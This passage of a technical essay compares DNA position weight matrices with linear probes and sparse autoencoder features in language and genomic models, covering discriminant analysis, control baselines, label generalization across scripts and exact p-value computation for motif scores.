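One of their networks was trained on 8,062 aligned sequences of the Kunitz domain, a protein segment that blocks protein-cutting enzymes. One of its 100 hidden units gives large weights to two positively charged amino acids at position 12, which touches the enzyme trypsin. Several segments known to block trypsin give this unit a large input, and segments known not to block it give an input near zero or below. A second unit responds to a contact between positions 45 and 49. Its inputs cluster near −2.5 if the charges there are positive and negative, and near 1.5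 if they are reversed. A strongly negative input to this unit therefore identifies a specific pattern, unlike a strongly negative weight-matrix score, which only indicates a bad match.

### Log-odds for continuous activations

Researchers cannot count the values of an activation as they count letters, because the values are continuous and hardly ever repeat exactly. They need a model of how the values are distributed. The standard one assumes that activations with the concept form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud around a mean m₁, and that activations without it form a cloud of the same shape around a mean m₀. The covariance matrix S describes the shared shape: how much each coordinate varies, and how the coordinates vary together. The probability density of an activation x in a cloud with mean m is proportional to exp(−½(x − m)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m)), so the log-odds are

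log [p(x | concept) / p(x | background)] = ½(x − m₀)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m₀) − ½(x − m₁)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m₁)

Multiplying out the brackets produces the term ½xᵀS⁻¹x twice with opposite signs. It cancels because S is the same for both clouds, and only a linear function of x remains:

s(x) = w·x + c

w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

c = −½(m₁ᵀS⁻¹m₁ − m₀ᵀS⁻¹m₀)

This is linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same direction to separate states in which a language model repeats itself, or conforms to a user's stated opinion, from states in which it does not. The score here uses the natural logarithm, so dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits.

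If the coordinates vary independently, S is a diagonal matrix of the variances σᵢ², and each coordinate adds its own term to the score, with weight (m₁ᵢ − m₀ᵢ)/σᵢ². As *Classic machine learning methods* (2023) points out, linear discriminant analysis is then the same as naive Bayes, which treats all measurements as independent within each class. Weight matrices rely on the same assumption about the positions of a motif.

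The two derivations still differ in that independence alone makes the score linear for DNA but not for activations. The DNA score is linear because any table of four numbers is a linear function of four zeros and ones. For activations, independence gives only a sum of one function per coordinate. Each function is a straight line if the two clouds are Gaussian with equal variance, but generally not otherwise. Suppose a coordinate has mean 0 both with and without the concept, but variance 4 with it and 1 without it. The log-odds are then 3x²/8 − 0.69, which is positive when x is above 1.36 or below −1.36. The formula for w gives this coordinate a weight of zero, so a linear probe built from it cannot use this evidence, though a quadratic score could. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026) treats the quadratic version, in which each class has its own covariance, as the general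 case and the linear one as a simplification with a measurable downside.

A two-dimensional example shows how much S matters. Let the concept's mean be m₁ = (2, 1), the background's mean m₀ = (0, 0) and all variances 1. If the coordinates are independent, the score is

s(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 2.5

If they have a correlation of 0.8 in both clouds, the score is

s(x) = 3.33x₁ − 1.67x₂ − 2.5

With a cutoff of zero, where both models are equally probable, the first detector accepts the point (1, 1) with a score of 0.5, while the second rejects it with a score of −0.83.

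The weight of x₂ has become negative even though x₂ is higher on average when the concept is present. For example, x₁ = 1 is halfway between the two means of x₁, so on its own it favours neither the background nor the concept. If the coordinates were independent, the expected x₂ would be 0 under the background and 1 under the concept, so observing x₂ = 1 would favour the concept. With the correlation, the expected x₂ also depends on x₁. Since x₁ = 1 is above the background's mean and below the concept's, the expected x₂ rises to 0.8 under the background and falls to 0.2 under the concept, so observing x₂ = 1 favours the background.

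If the coordinates are correlated and both classes are equally common, the correct detector misclassifies 13% of points, and the detector that assumes independence misclassifies 19%. The added error is not disastrous, which helps explain why crude detectors often work.

### Three probes for one concept

Difference-of-means probes use m₁ − m₀ as the weights, which is (2, 1) in the example regardless of the correlation. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) describes this as linear discriminant analysis, assuming the cloud is equally wide in all directions. The difference of means doesn't give an offset, so the same paper fits one by logistic regression.

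Logistic regression makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. It models the probability of the concept as

P(concept | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + c)))

and adjusts w and c together until the labels in the training set are as probable as possible. This is also the shape of the formula that Ruan and Stormo use for binding, in which the protein's concentration shifts the offset. In a probe the offset absorbs the base rate of the training set. If half of the training examples contain the concept, the ideal offset in the example is −2.5. If one in a hundred does, it is −2.5 + ln(1/99) = −7.1, with the same weights. At the concept's own mean, (2, 1), the first probe gives a probability of 92% and the second gives 11%. A weight matrix keeps the base rate out of the score, so users have to bring it in when they set the cutoff.

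*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) proves that logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis find the same direction when the Gaussian model is right and data are unlimited. With limited data, the two directions can differ widely. The covariance matrix for an activation of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and according to *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* (2025), the estimate of this matrix becomes unstable or impossible to invert when the number of coordinates is close to or greater than the number of examples. Probe builders can instead assume that coordinates are independent, as biologists do for positions, but this discards all correlations.

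A compromise called shrinkage mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) uses it to separate human from machine-written text, and Wang and colleagues use it with a 10% share for the identity. Like pseudocounts in a weight matrix, shrinkage pulls an estimate from too few examples towards a simple default. In the example with correlation 0.8, it changes the decision on the point (1, 1) from reject to accept once the identity's share exceeds 37.5%. At 100%, the weights are those of the difference of means.

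*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) fitted all three probes to activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether the model would follow the developer's instruction or the user's when the two conflicted. The table gives each probe's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, at its best layer.

| Probe | Weights | Best balanced accuracy |
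|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | m₁ − m₀ | 0.81 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀) | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression | fitted to labels | 0.92 |

A classifier given only the conflict type, the prompt style and the position of each instruction reached 0.80. The difference of means added almost nothing to this baseline, but correcting for covariance added a lot.

The three directions had little in common. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Its average absolute value across layers was 0.022 between the difference of means and the corrected direction, 0.069 between the difference of means and logistic regression, and 0.296 between the corrected direction and logistic regression. For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the average would be about 0.012. In the two-dimensional example, the cosine between the weights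 with and without correlation is 0.6, so some divergence is normal, and it can be much larger when thousands of coordinates vary by very different amounts. The 0.296 matters more, because those two directions should coincide under the Gaussian model with enough data. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained logistic regression on 5,000 examples, not many more than the number of coordinates, so the gap could come from the small sample, non-Gaussian clouds, or both.

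Reading a probe's weights as a description of the concept is therefore risky. Marks and Tegmark give one reason. Suppose a network represents truth along one direction and another property along a second direction that is not at right angles to the first. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the second direction to reduce interference, which helps classification but moves the weights off the truth direction. The difference of means does not tilt this way.

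They tested the idea by adding each probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measuring the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model treated the statements as true. With probes trained on statements about cities, the difference of means scored 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B and logistic regression scored 0.13. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, so the large advantage does not hold across models. Biologists can check a weight against the binding energy of a letter. The closest equivalent for a probe is an intervention like this one, because a probe can classify statements accurately even if adding its direction has little effect on the model.

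### The SAE encoder as a score with a cutoff

With its constants merged into one number b, the SAE encoder has the form

f(x) = max(0, w·x + b)

so w·x is the score and −b is the cutoff. Above the cutoff, the activity is the amount by which the score exceeds it. Two activations that miss the cutoff by a little and by a lot both give zero, whereas a weight matrix would still rank them.

An SAE feature's activity is computed with the same formula as a probe's score, but an SAE is trained differently. Its loss is the reconstruction error plus the total feature activity times a constant λ, which sets how strongly the loss penalizes activity. *SAE-RNA* (Kim and Nam, 2026) uses this loss on activations from an RNA language model. The loss has no term for a concept, a background or the probability of either. A feature's activity is therefore not by construction a log-odds score, although it may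 track log-odds after training.

What the bias does becomes clearer from a derivation in *AbsTopK* (2025), which treats the encoder as a single step of an optimisation. Suppose that the feature directions dᵢ are fixed and one wants activities that reconstruct x cheaply. Starting with all activities at zero, one moves each activity in the direction that reduces the squared error, subtracts the price of using the feature, and replaces negative results with zero. With a step of size 1 and the squared error halved for convenience, this gives

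fᵢ = max(0, dᵢ·x − λ)

The cutoff here is the sparsity penalty for using a feature. A feature becomes active when it improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty it adds, regardless of whether the concept is more likely present than absent. For a unit vector along (2, 1), the point (1, 1) has a score of 1.34, so a penalty of 1 gives an activity of 0.34 and a penalty of 1.5 gives zero. Real encoders learn w and b freely, so the cutoff can differ from the penalty, but training still optimizes it only for reconstruction and sparsity.

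Other SAEs change the cutoff rule. A JumpReLU encoder outputs the full score when it exceeds the cutoff, instead of subtracting the cutoff from it. A TopK encoder keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring features, so whether a feature is active depends on the other features' scores as well as its own, which no fixed cutoff on a single score can reproduce. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that ReLU encoders (the kind above) and JumpReLU encoders both activate each feature on one side of a flat boundary (a half-space), so using either one assumes that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others.

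A concept that lies in the middle of others breaks this assumption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) constructed such a case with artificial data and measured detection by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best single ReLU feature reached 0.405, while seven together reached 0.887, because each excluded different neighbours. A concept may also need several features because the dictionary is badly aligned, even if it is not surrounded. One well-aligned feature can perfectly detect a concept at the edge, but a badly aligned dictionary gave 0.475 with one feature and 0.996 with three.

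### What "position" means in a network

The algebra carries over to networks more easily than the idea of a position does. Each position in a motif holds one of four letters and means the same thing in every aligned site. In a network, coordinates, tokens and the words of the input each resemble a position only in some ways.

Coordinates fit the formula best, since a probe has one weight per coordinate and adds up the products. However, a coordinate can take a continuous range of values, whereas a position in DNA holds one of four letters. One could divide each coordinate's range into four intervals and count how often activations fall into each, which would give a table like a weight matrix, but the boundaries would be arbitrary. The choice of axes is a harder problem. In the example with correlation 0.8, the sum and the difference of the two coordinates are independent, so a detector that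 assumes independence becomes correct once the axes are rotated. The positions of a DNA site can't be rotated this way, because a mixture of its first and second letters is not a letter. The fortieth coordinate is always the same unit within one layer of one model, but not across models, so Wang and colleagues have to align different networks on matched examples before comparing them.

Consecutive tokens have an order, unlike the coordinates of an activation vector. A detector for four tokens could use a separate weight vector for each and add the four scores, as a weight matrix does for four letters. But it would need examples in which the concept always takes up four tokens, with the same part in the same place. Writers express one idea in many ways and at many lengths, so examples usually can't be aligned to a fixed window of tokens. Most probes avoid the problem by using the activation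 at a single token chosen by a rule. Marks and Tegmark used the punctuation mark at the end of each statement. When they used the last word instead, the activations sometimes clustered by that word, with all the statements ending in "China" together whether they were true or false.

The input text does have an alphabet, so a researcher could collect the passages that activate a feature, line them up at the token where the activity is highest, and count the tokens before and after it. This is practical for RNA, which has only four letters. Kim and Nam collect the stretches that most strongly activate each feature and count the letters and short words in them, but they pass the counts to a language model for labelling instead of building a matrix. For English, a table of ten positions over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have 500,000 entries, and most of the tokens would never occur in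 the sample. The table would also describe the texts that activate the feature, not the activations, so two different wordings that produced the same activation would look unrelated in the table.

For a background, a biologist can use the genome's letter frequencies, which are imperfect but easy to obtain. Activations have no ready-made background, so for each of these readings the researcher must choose examples without the concept. That choice affects m₀ and S, and therefore every weight. If the background mean in the independent example moves from (0, 0) to (0, 1), the score becomes 2x₁ − 2, so the second coordinate no longer affects it and the point (1, 1) scores zero.

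The effect is large in practice. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared activations from altered prompts with activations from the originals, for six properties such as a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. The six differences of means pointed in nearly the same direction because they mostly captured the fact that the prompt had been changed. Probes trained to separate the classes gave six directions almost at right angles to one another, with an average cosine of 0.05 in Qwen3-235B. A difference of means from such data would respond to edited prompts in general, whichever property it was meant to detect.

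## Tests of log-odds scores against learned features

SAE features could behave like log-odds scores even though they aren't trained to. Bricken and colleagues tested this on four kinds of text: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a code that writes binary data as ordinary characters. For each kind, they wrote a log-odds score by hand, took the SAE feature most active on such text, and measured how closely the two agreed. The features came from a dictionary of 4,096 for a very small transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer.

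The researchers had a reason to expect feature activity to agree with log-odds scores. In its last step, a language model computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Logits are the logarithms of these probabilities, up to an additive constant, and in a one-layer model each active feature adds to them almost in proportion to its activity. A feature that tracked the log-likelihood of a context would therefore shift the predictions by about the right amount.

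### A log-odds score for text

For a string of tokens s, the score is

log [P(s | context) / P(s)]

A weight matrix divides by the probability of s when the pattern is absent, whereas the true ratio, P(s | context) / P(s), divides by the probability of s in all text, including the context. Since P(s) is at least P(context) × P(s | context), the true ratio cannot exceed 1/P(context).

Bricken and colleagues estimated P(s) by multiplying the overall frequencies of the tokens in s, which treats the tokens as independent. Biologists make the same assumption when they use single-letter frequencies as the background. For P(s | DNA), they used a factor of 1/4 for each letter, as in a random string of A, C, G and T. For base64, they used 1/64 for each of the 64 permitted characters and 10⁻¹⁰ for any other character.

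Suppose a text contains the tokens "is", "GGA", "ATC" and "CAG", where "is" makes up 1% of all tokens and each of the other three makes up one in 100,000. The DNA model gives "CAG" a probability of 1/64, about 1,560 times its overall frequency, so "CAG" scores 10.6 bits. If each character other than the four DNA letters gets a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, as in the base64 model, "is" scores −59.8 bits.

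A feature's activity at one token can depend on the tokens before it, so the score has to take them into account too. Bricken and colleagues scored runs of different lengths that all ended at the current token, and kept the highest score. At CAG, the candidates are:

| Run of tokens | Score (bits) |
|---|---|
| CAG | 10.6 |
| ATC CAG | 21.2 |
| GGA ATC CAG | 31.8 |
| is GGA ATC CAG | −28.0 |

The maximum covers the whole stretch of DNA and leaves out the English word, without anyone fixing the length of the window in advance. Because the score is a sum over tokens, a program can find it in one pass. If token t alone scores ℓₜ, the best run ending there scores

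Mₜ = ℓₜ + max(0, Mₜ₋₁)

A single token such as CAT may be DNA or an English word in capitals, so for DNA, Bricken and colleagues considered only runs of at least two tokens.

In the example, 31.8 bits is too high to be a true likelihood ratio. The ratio cannot exceed 1/P(context), so 31.8 bits could be correct only if DNA made up less than one part in 3.8 billion of the text. The training data for an SAE trained on 8 billion activations would then have included about two tokens of DNA. The error comes from the background, where multiplying token frequencies makes P(s) far too small because tokens such as GGA and ATC are rare overall but often occur together. Single-letter frequencies caused a similar error in *P. aeruginosa*, where they made runs of A and T look rarer than they are.

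The scores for Arabic and Hebrew avoid this problem. Bayes' rule gives P(s | Arabic) = P(Arabic | s) × P(s) / P(Arabic), so P(s) cancels and the ratio becomes

P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic)

Unicode, the standard that numbers characters, puts Arabic characters in their own blocks. Bricken and colleagues set P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character of s is in those blocks, and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the text, so an all-Arabic string scores 9.6 bits and a string with any other character scores −23.6. The tokenizer often splits one Arabic character into two tokens. When s is only a fragment of a character, they set the probability to the share of the fragment's occurrences that were in Arabic script. Apart from these fragments, the score takes only two values, so it works more like a lookup than a sum of evidence.

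### How closely the features agree

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active. This share rises with the feature's activity, from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activity is above 5. By Bayes' rule, a barely active feature provides about 8 bits of evidence for Arabic, and activity above 5 provides about 15 bits.

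The feature also misses some Arabic. In a random sample of text, it was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a second Arabic feature was active at exactly those places. When a character is split into two tokens, the feature usually responds only to the last, and a third feature responds to the first. Across 40 million tokens, the feature's activity correlated at 0.74 with the Arabic score, thresholded at zero.

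Bricken and colleagues reduced the DNA score to its sign and found a correlation of 0.8 with the feature. They then read examples where the score and the feature disagreed, and in all but two the feature correctly indicated DNA. For example, the score was negative on "TGG AGT" because of the space. The feature was also active on the opening of "5'-TCT", notation that comes just before a DNA sequence. In one case the score was positive and the feature was inactive on real DNA, but the feature became active at the next token. The correlation of 0.8 therefore understates how well this feature detects DNA.

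The other two correlations were lower. The table's last column gives each feature's correlation with its closest counterpart in a second transformer, which Bricken and colleagues trained on the same dataset from a different random start.

| Context | Model of the context | Correlation with score | Correlation with counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | four random letters | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | Unicode blocks | 0.74 | 0.91 |
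| Hebrew script | Unicode blocks | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 64 random characters | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The base64 feature agrees much better with its counterpart than with the hand-written score, which suggests that the score is the main problem. Bricken and colleagues think the score is too broad. It compares base64 only with text in general, so hexadecimal strings, which use only the digits and the letters A to F, also get a high score, even though the SAE has a separate feature for them. In Hebrew, some of the shortfall may come from a second feature that responds to the first half of split characters.

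These correlations are a better test of detection than of log-odds. The DNA score was reduced to yes or no, and the Arabic score has almost no values in between, so neither correlation can show whether a feature's activity rises in proportion to the log-odds. The rise from 25% to 98% shows that stronger activity is stronger evidence, as it should be for a log-odds score, but a quadratic or logarithmic relationship would give the same order.

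Bricken and colleagues call the four features "cherry-picked". They chose contexts that a simple formula could describe, and note that it would be difficult to write one for most other features, such as a feature for text about fantasy games, so the four may be unusually clean. One of the team also rated 412 ranges of activity from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were features and which were neurons, for how specific each interpretation was and how well it fitted the examples. The median rating was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. This makes it less likely that the four are rare exceptions, but the ratings measure whether a person can interpret a feature, not whether it matches a log-odds score.

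Using a one-layer model also makes agreement more likely, because the argument from logits depends on features acting almost linearly on the output, which is not true of models in general. Bricken and colleagues accept that their results are therefore less likely to carry over to deeper networks, although they point to other studies that found interpretable features there.

### Known motifs in models of DNA and RNA

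Biologists have already compiled log-odds scores for hundreds of DNA motifs, independently of any work on SAEs, whereas no such formula exists for a topic like fantasy games. Researchers can therefore test the features of a language model trained on DNA against existing scores, instead of inventing a score for a feature after seeing it.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) trained an SAE with 8,192 features on activations from the third layer of HyenaDNA, a small model trained on the human genome with one letter per token. To test the features, they took the JASPAR sites on human chromosome 14, filtered them by frequency and statistical significance, and labelled every letter as inside or outside a site of each motif. They counted a feature as active when its activity exceeded 0.15, then calculated precision and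 recall letter by letter.

Some features matched single letters, including one that was active at the Cs along a 500-letter stretch. Others matched motifs, including two for zinc finger proteins, a large class of transcription factors, and one for a protein family involved in muscle development. Guan and colleagues report that the motif features had relatively high precision but variable recall, which they attribute to the complexity and redundancy of regulatory DNA.

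Letter-by-letter scoring may explain part of the low recall. A feature that responds only to the last letter of a ten-letter motif can find every site and still have a recall of 10%. HyenaDNA also reads from left to right, so its activation at the first letter of a site can't reflect the other nine. The JASPAR sites are places where a weight matrix scores above a cutoff, not places where experiments found a bound protein. The study therefore measures how well one detector with a cutoff reproduces another, and a feature that identified real binding better than the matrix would be scored as less precise.

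RNA is harder to test because its function depends on how the molecule folds, so Kim and Nam compared features with fold annotations instead of a matrix. They trained SAEs with 10,240 features on six layers of RiNALMo, an RNA language model with 650 million parameters, and examined where the features were active in 2,000 annotated sequences. They kept only features active in at least ten sequences. The annotations separate stems, where two stretches of the molecule pair up, from hairpin loops, where it turns back on itself, and several other structures. The table lists six features and the structure that contained the largest share of each one's activity.

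| Layer | Letters | Main structure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | runs of G | stem | 55% |
| 9 | rich in G and C | stem | 75% |
| 9 | runs of G | external loop | 89% |
| 9 | runs of A | hairpin loop (no dominant structure) | 40% |
| 18 | runs of C | hairpin loop | 80% |
| 18 | rich in U | hairpin loop | 100% |

Each share has to be compared with how common the structure is. If half of all letters were in stems, a feature with 55% of its activity there would be only slightly more active in stems than chance predicts. G and C pair strongly and so tend to occur in stems, which means a feature that responded only to those letters would appear to detect stems without any information about folding. Kim and Nam present the method as exploratory. They warn that isolated peaks in long sequences may be noise or effects of the cutoff, and that no standard exists for choosing the cutoff or the layer.

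Researchers have also applied SAEs to other models of DNA, and *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* comes closest to turning features back into weight matrices. The study trained SAEs on the early layers of Borzoi, a network that predicts gene activity from DNA. It then used motif-finding software to derive matrices for the features and compared these with databases of known motifs. Hundreds of matrices were significant. Early layers combine only nearby letters, so their features should look the most like weight matrices.

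The largest model in this group is Evo 2. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, its developers trained it on 9 trillion letters of DNA and found that it represents transcription factor binding sites, among other structures. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAE features from Evo 2 with the model's raw activations on 55 kinds of human genome annotation. The features were more interpretable on 42 of them, and on 26 of those they reached an F1 score above 0.7. Features from the middle layers did best.

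A feature that matches selected examples well can still be an unreliable detector. Evo 2's developers highlighted one feature that is active on prophages, the DNA of viruses that have inserted themselves into bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested it on many genomes. Because a prophage is far longer than a motif, a clustering step joined the feature's activity into regions. With this step, the feature reached an average Matthews correlation of 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is close to the 0.680 reached by a classifier trained on Evo 2 for the task, even though the feature was learned without labels. But the average hides differences between genomes. The feature marked prophages cleanly in some, while in others it was noisy or active outside them.

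The choice of layer can also change which annotation a feature appears to match. *Hidden State Genomics* trained SAEs on all 24 layers of another DNA model, the 500-million-parameter Nucleotide Transformer, and found that labels based on correlation with known annotations were inconsistent across layers.

### Controls as a background model

Unlike a weight-matrix score, a correlation between a feature and a motif has no built-in background, so researchers need a control to show how good a match to expect if the feature were unrelated to the motif.

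Ali (2026), in *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features*, found that leaving out this step produced hundreds of spurious matches between SAE features and weight matrices. Ali trained the SAEs on the Nucleotide Transformer and on DNABERT-2, which divides DNA into tokens differently. The spurious matches were caused by repeated sequences and by the share of G and C in the DNA. For example, a feature that is active wherever G and C are common will overlap with the matches of any GC-rich matrix, even if it responds to no particular order of letters.

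Ali addressed this by comparing sequences with the same composition and using data on where proteins bind, not just on where their motifs occur. Ali also removed one feature at a time from the model's activations and measured the change in the model's predictions. This test covered three transcription factors in both models, with 15 features for each of the six combinations, and between 7 and 14 of the 15 passed. Neither randomly chosen features nor features selected with scrambled binding labels gave a detectable signal. The features that passed had already survived an earlier selection, so these fractions don't measure how common such features are in the whole dictionary.

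*Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) points out that researchers routinely recommend backgrounds matched for G and C without saying how to match them. The paper evaluates attribution methods, which estimate how much each input letter contributed to a model's output, but tests of SAE features need the same kind of background. For each transcription factor, the paper's procedure takes 512-letter windows centred on binding sites and sorts them into bins by their share of G and C, with each bin two percentage points wide. It then draws other windows from the genome until each bin has as many background windows as binding-site windows. This worked for 262 factors, after six with too few sites were excluded. If a procedure returned fewer windows or a different mix without reporting it, the rate at which a method appears to recover motifs would change.

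For text, the corresponding worry is that an SAE may find structure in the words instead of in what the network has learned. Bricken and colleagues tested this by training an SAE on a network that had learned nothing, which they made by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer transformer. Many of the SAE's features were for single tokens, such as "span" or "file". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could find no sensible interpretation for them.

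Larger networks gave a less reassuring result. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- the model at initialisation, before any training;
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
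- a model with the same replacement everywhere except in the embeddings and the output weights;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding.

They then used a language model to score 100 features from each SAE. The model read examples of text on which a feature was active and wrote an explanation of the feature. Given new examples with some tokens marked, it used the explanation to judge whether the marks showed where the feature was active. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

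In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with noise embeddings stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, which fits the clearer difference Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer model. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the network has learned.

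The two types of control resemble two types of background sequence. Noise embeddings destroy the identity of the words, much as a uniform random sequence lacks the composition of a real genome, and a method can easily beat either. Random weights keep the words and their frequencies and remove only what training added, much as a composition-matched sequence keeps the genome's GC content. Heap and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why SAEs find interpretable features even in networks with random weights, but leave open which is right. Language itself may be sparse, since any given concept is absent from most text, and a random network may largely preserve that sparsity. Alternatively, random networks may amplify sparse structure or create some of their own.

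They also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and this showed a difference that the scores had not. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, whereas in random models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. This helps in judging the Arabic and DNA results. A random network could contain a feature for a single Arabic token, but that feature would be active on only a small part of Arabic text and could hardly reach a correlation of 0.74. DNA is a harder test than Arabic because tokens such as CAT also occur in other text, so the feature has to depend on context.

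Some studies of DNA models now include this control. *Decode-gLM* reports SAE features for more than 100 kinds of annotation in the Nucleotide Transformer, and uses a randomly initialised version to confirm that the model learned them in training. One feature matched a regulatory element from a human virus, although the developers had excluded viral genomes from the training data. Further investigation showed that viral sequences had contaminated the reference databases. The feature had correctly detected a pattern that nobody expected in the data, which is hard to explain by how the researchers chose their labels.

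### Labels across languages and scripts

Even a learned feature may not detect everything its label describes. Language models write most labels from the examples that activate a feature most strongly. Like a consensus sequence, such a label describes the best examples but not how the detector responds to weaker ones.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested labels with Serbian, which is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A program can convert one into the other letter by letter without loss, changing the script but not the language, wording or meaning. The study used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, plus paraphrases checked by native speakers. Karne ran them through Google's language model Gemma-3-27B and recorded which of 16,384 SAE features were active at the last token of each sentence.

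The features represent meaning across languages. Karne measured the overlap between two texts as the number of features active on both, divided by the number active on either. The overlap between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase reached 0.57 at the best layer, compared with an average of 0.13 for unrelated sentences. When only the script of a Serbian sentence was changed, the overlap averaged 0.73.

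To test the labels, Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and had labels describing a subject, such as "political leaders", rather than a language or style. These features should also be active on other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often they were inactive on those versions.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
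|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. The label does not indicate this gap. Karne suggests that the training data is the cause, because English makes up about 45% of a large public collection of web text, Russian 5–6% and Serbian about 0.2%, and Serbian websites use the Latin alphabet more often than Cyrillic. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, but the study did not test it by varying the training data.

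Part of the gap between English and Serbian comes from the design. Karne chose features because they were active on English and Russian versions of a sentence, which favours those languages. Karne also read only the last token, so a feature active on "skier" but not at the end of the sentence counts as a miss. The design explains the difference between the two Serbian scripts less easily. The Russian sentences used for selection are in Cyrillic, so any bias towards a script should have helped Cyrillic Serbian. Yet Cyrillic had more misses than Latin at every layer, and the difference grew from half a percentage point at layer 16 to nine points at layer 53.

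## Choosing a cutoff from score distributions and base rates

Turning a score into a detection requires a cutoff. Guan and colleagues used 0.15 for the activity of their DNA features, and Bricken and colleagues used zero for their Arabic score. Biologists can calculate a weight matrix's error rates at any cutoff before scanning any DNA, because the matrix and the background together determine how often each score occurs.

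### Two distributions of scores

The matrix for the ten invented sites gives a score to each of the 256 possible four-letter words. Under the uniform background all words are equally likely, while under the site model a few high-scoring words have most of the probability. The scores therefore have two overlapping distributions. The share of the background distribution at or above a cutoff is the false positive rate, which biologists call the p-value of that score. The share of the site distribution below the cutoff is the false negative rate.

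| Cutoff (bits) | Words that pass | Share of background that passes | Share of model-generated sites that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 2 | 0.8% | 42% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.6% | 71% |
| 2 | 8 | 3.1% | 81% |
| 1 | 14 | 5.5% | 86% |
| 0 | 26 | 10.2% | 93% |

Each step down the table finds more sites, but adds more false positives per extra site than the step before. Lowering the cutoff from 5.5 to 5 doubles the false positives and finds another 29% of the sites, while lowering it from 5 to 2 doubles the false positives again but finds only another 10%.

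### Exact p-values, column by column

Listing every word is practical for four letters but not for sixteen, which allow 4.3 billion words. The standard method, which Touzet and Varré (2007) describe in *Efficient and accurate P-value computation for Position Weight Matrices*, builds the distribution one column at a time. Let Qᵢ(s) be the probability that the first i letters of a background word add up to a score of s. Before any letters the total is certainly zero, so Q₀(0) = 1. After that,

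Qᵢ(s) = Σ q(b) × Qᵢ₋₁(s − wᵢ(b))

where the sum runs over the four letters b. A word can reach a total of s at column i only by having s − wᵢ(b) at the column before and then adding the letter b.

In the example, the first column gives three totals: 1.75 with probability 1/4, −1.14 with probability 1/4, and −3.46 with probability 1/2, because C and G have the same score. Adding the second column gives six totals. The highest is 3.65, for words that begin with TA, and has probability 1/16. The third column gives 18 totals and the fourth gives 36. The two highest of these 36 are 5.77 and 5.21, each with probability 1/128. The p-value of a score is the sum of Q₄ over all totals at least that high, so a cutoff of 5 has a p-value of 1/128 + 1/128 = 1/64, or 1.6%.

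The program saves work by storing each total once, however many words lead to it. It can also drop a partial total as soon as even the best remaining letters could not raise it to the cutoff. After two columns, the remaining letters can add at most 2.12 bits, so with a cutoff of 5 the program only needs to keep the total of 3.65.

Log-odds scores have many decimals, however, and long matrices can produce a vast number of distinct totals. For one JASPAR matrix of length 12, Touzet and Varré counted more than a million even after rounding to six decimals. Coarser rounding is faster but shifts some words across the cutoff. At a p-value of 0.001, rounding to three decimals changed the number of words that passed for 55% of 123 JASPAR matrices. The error was only 0.3% in the case they describe in detail, where the rounded matrix passed 4,034,054 words instead of 4,045,101.

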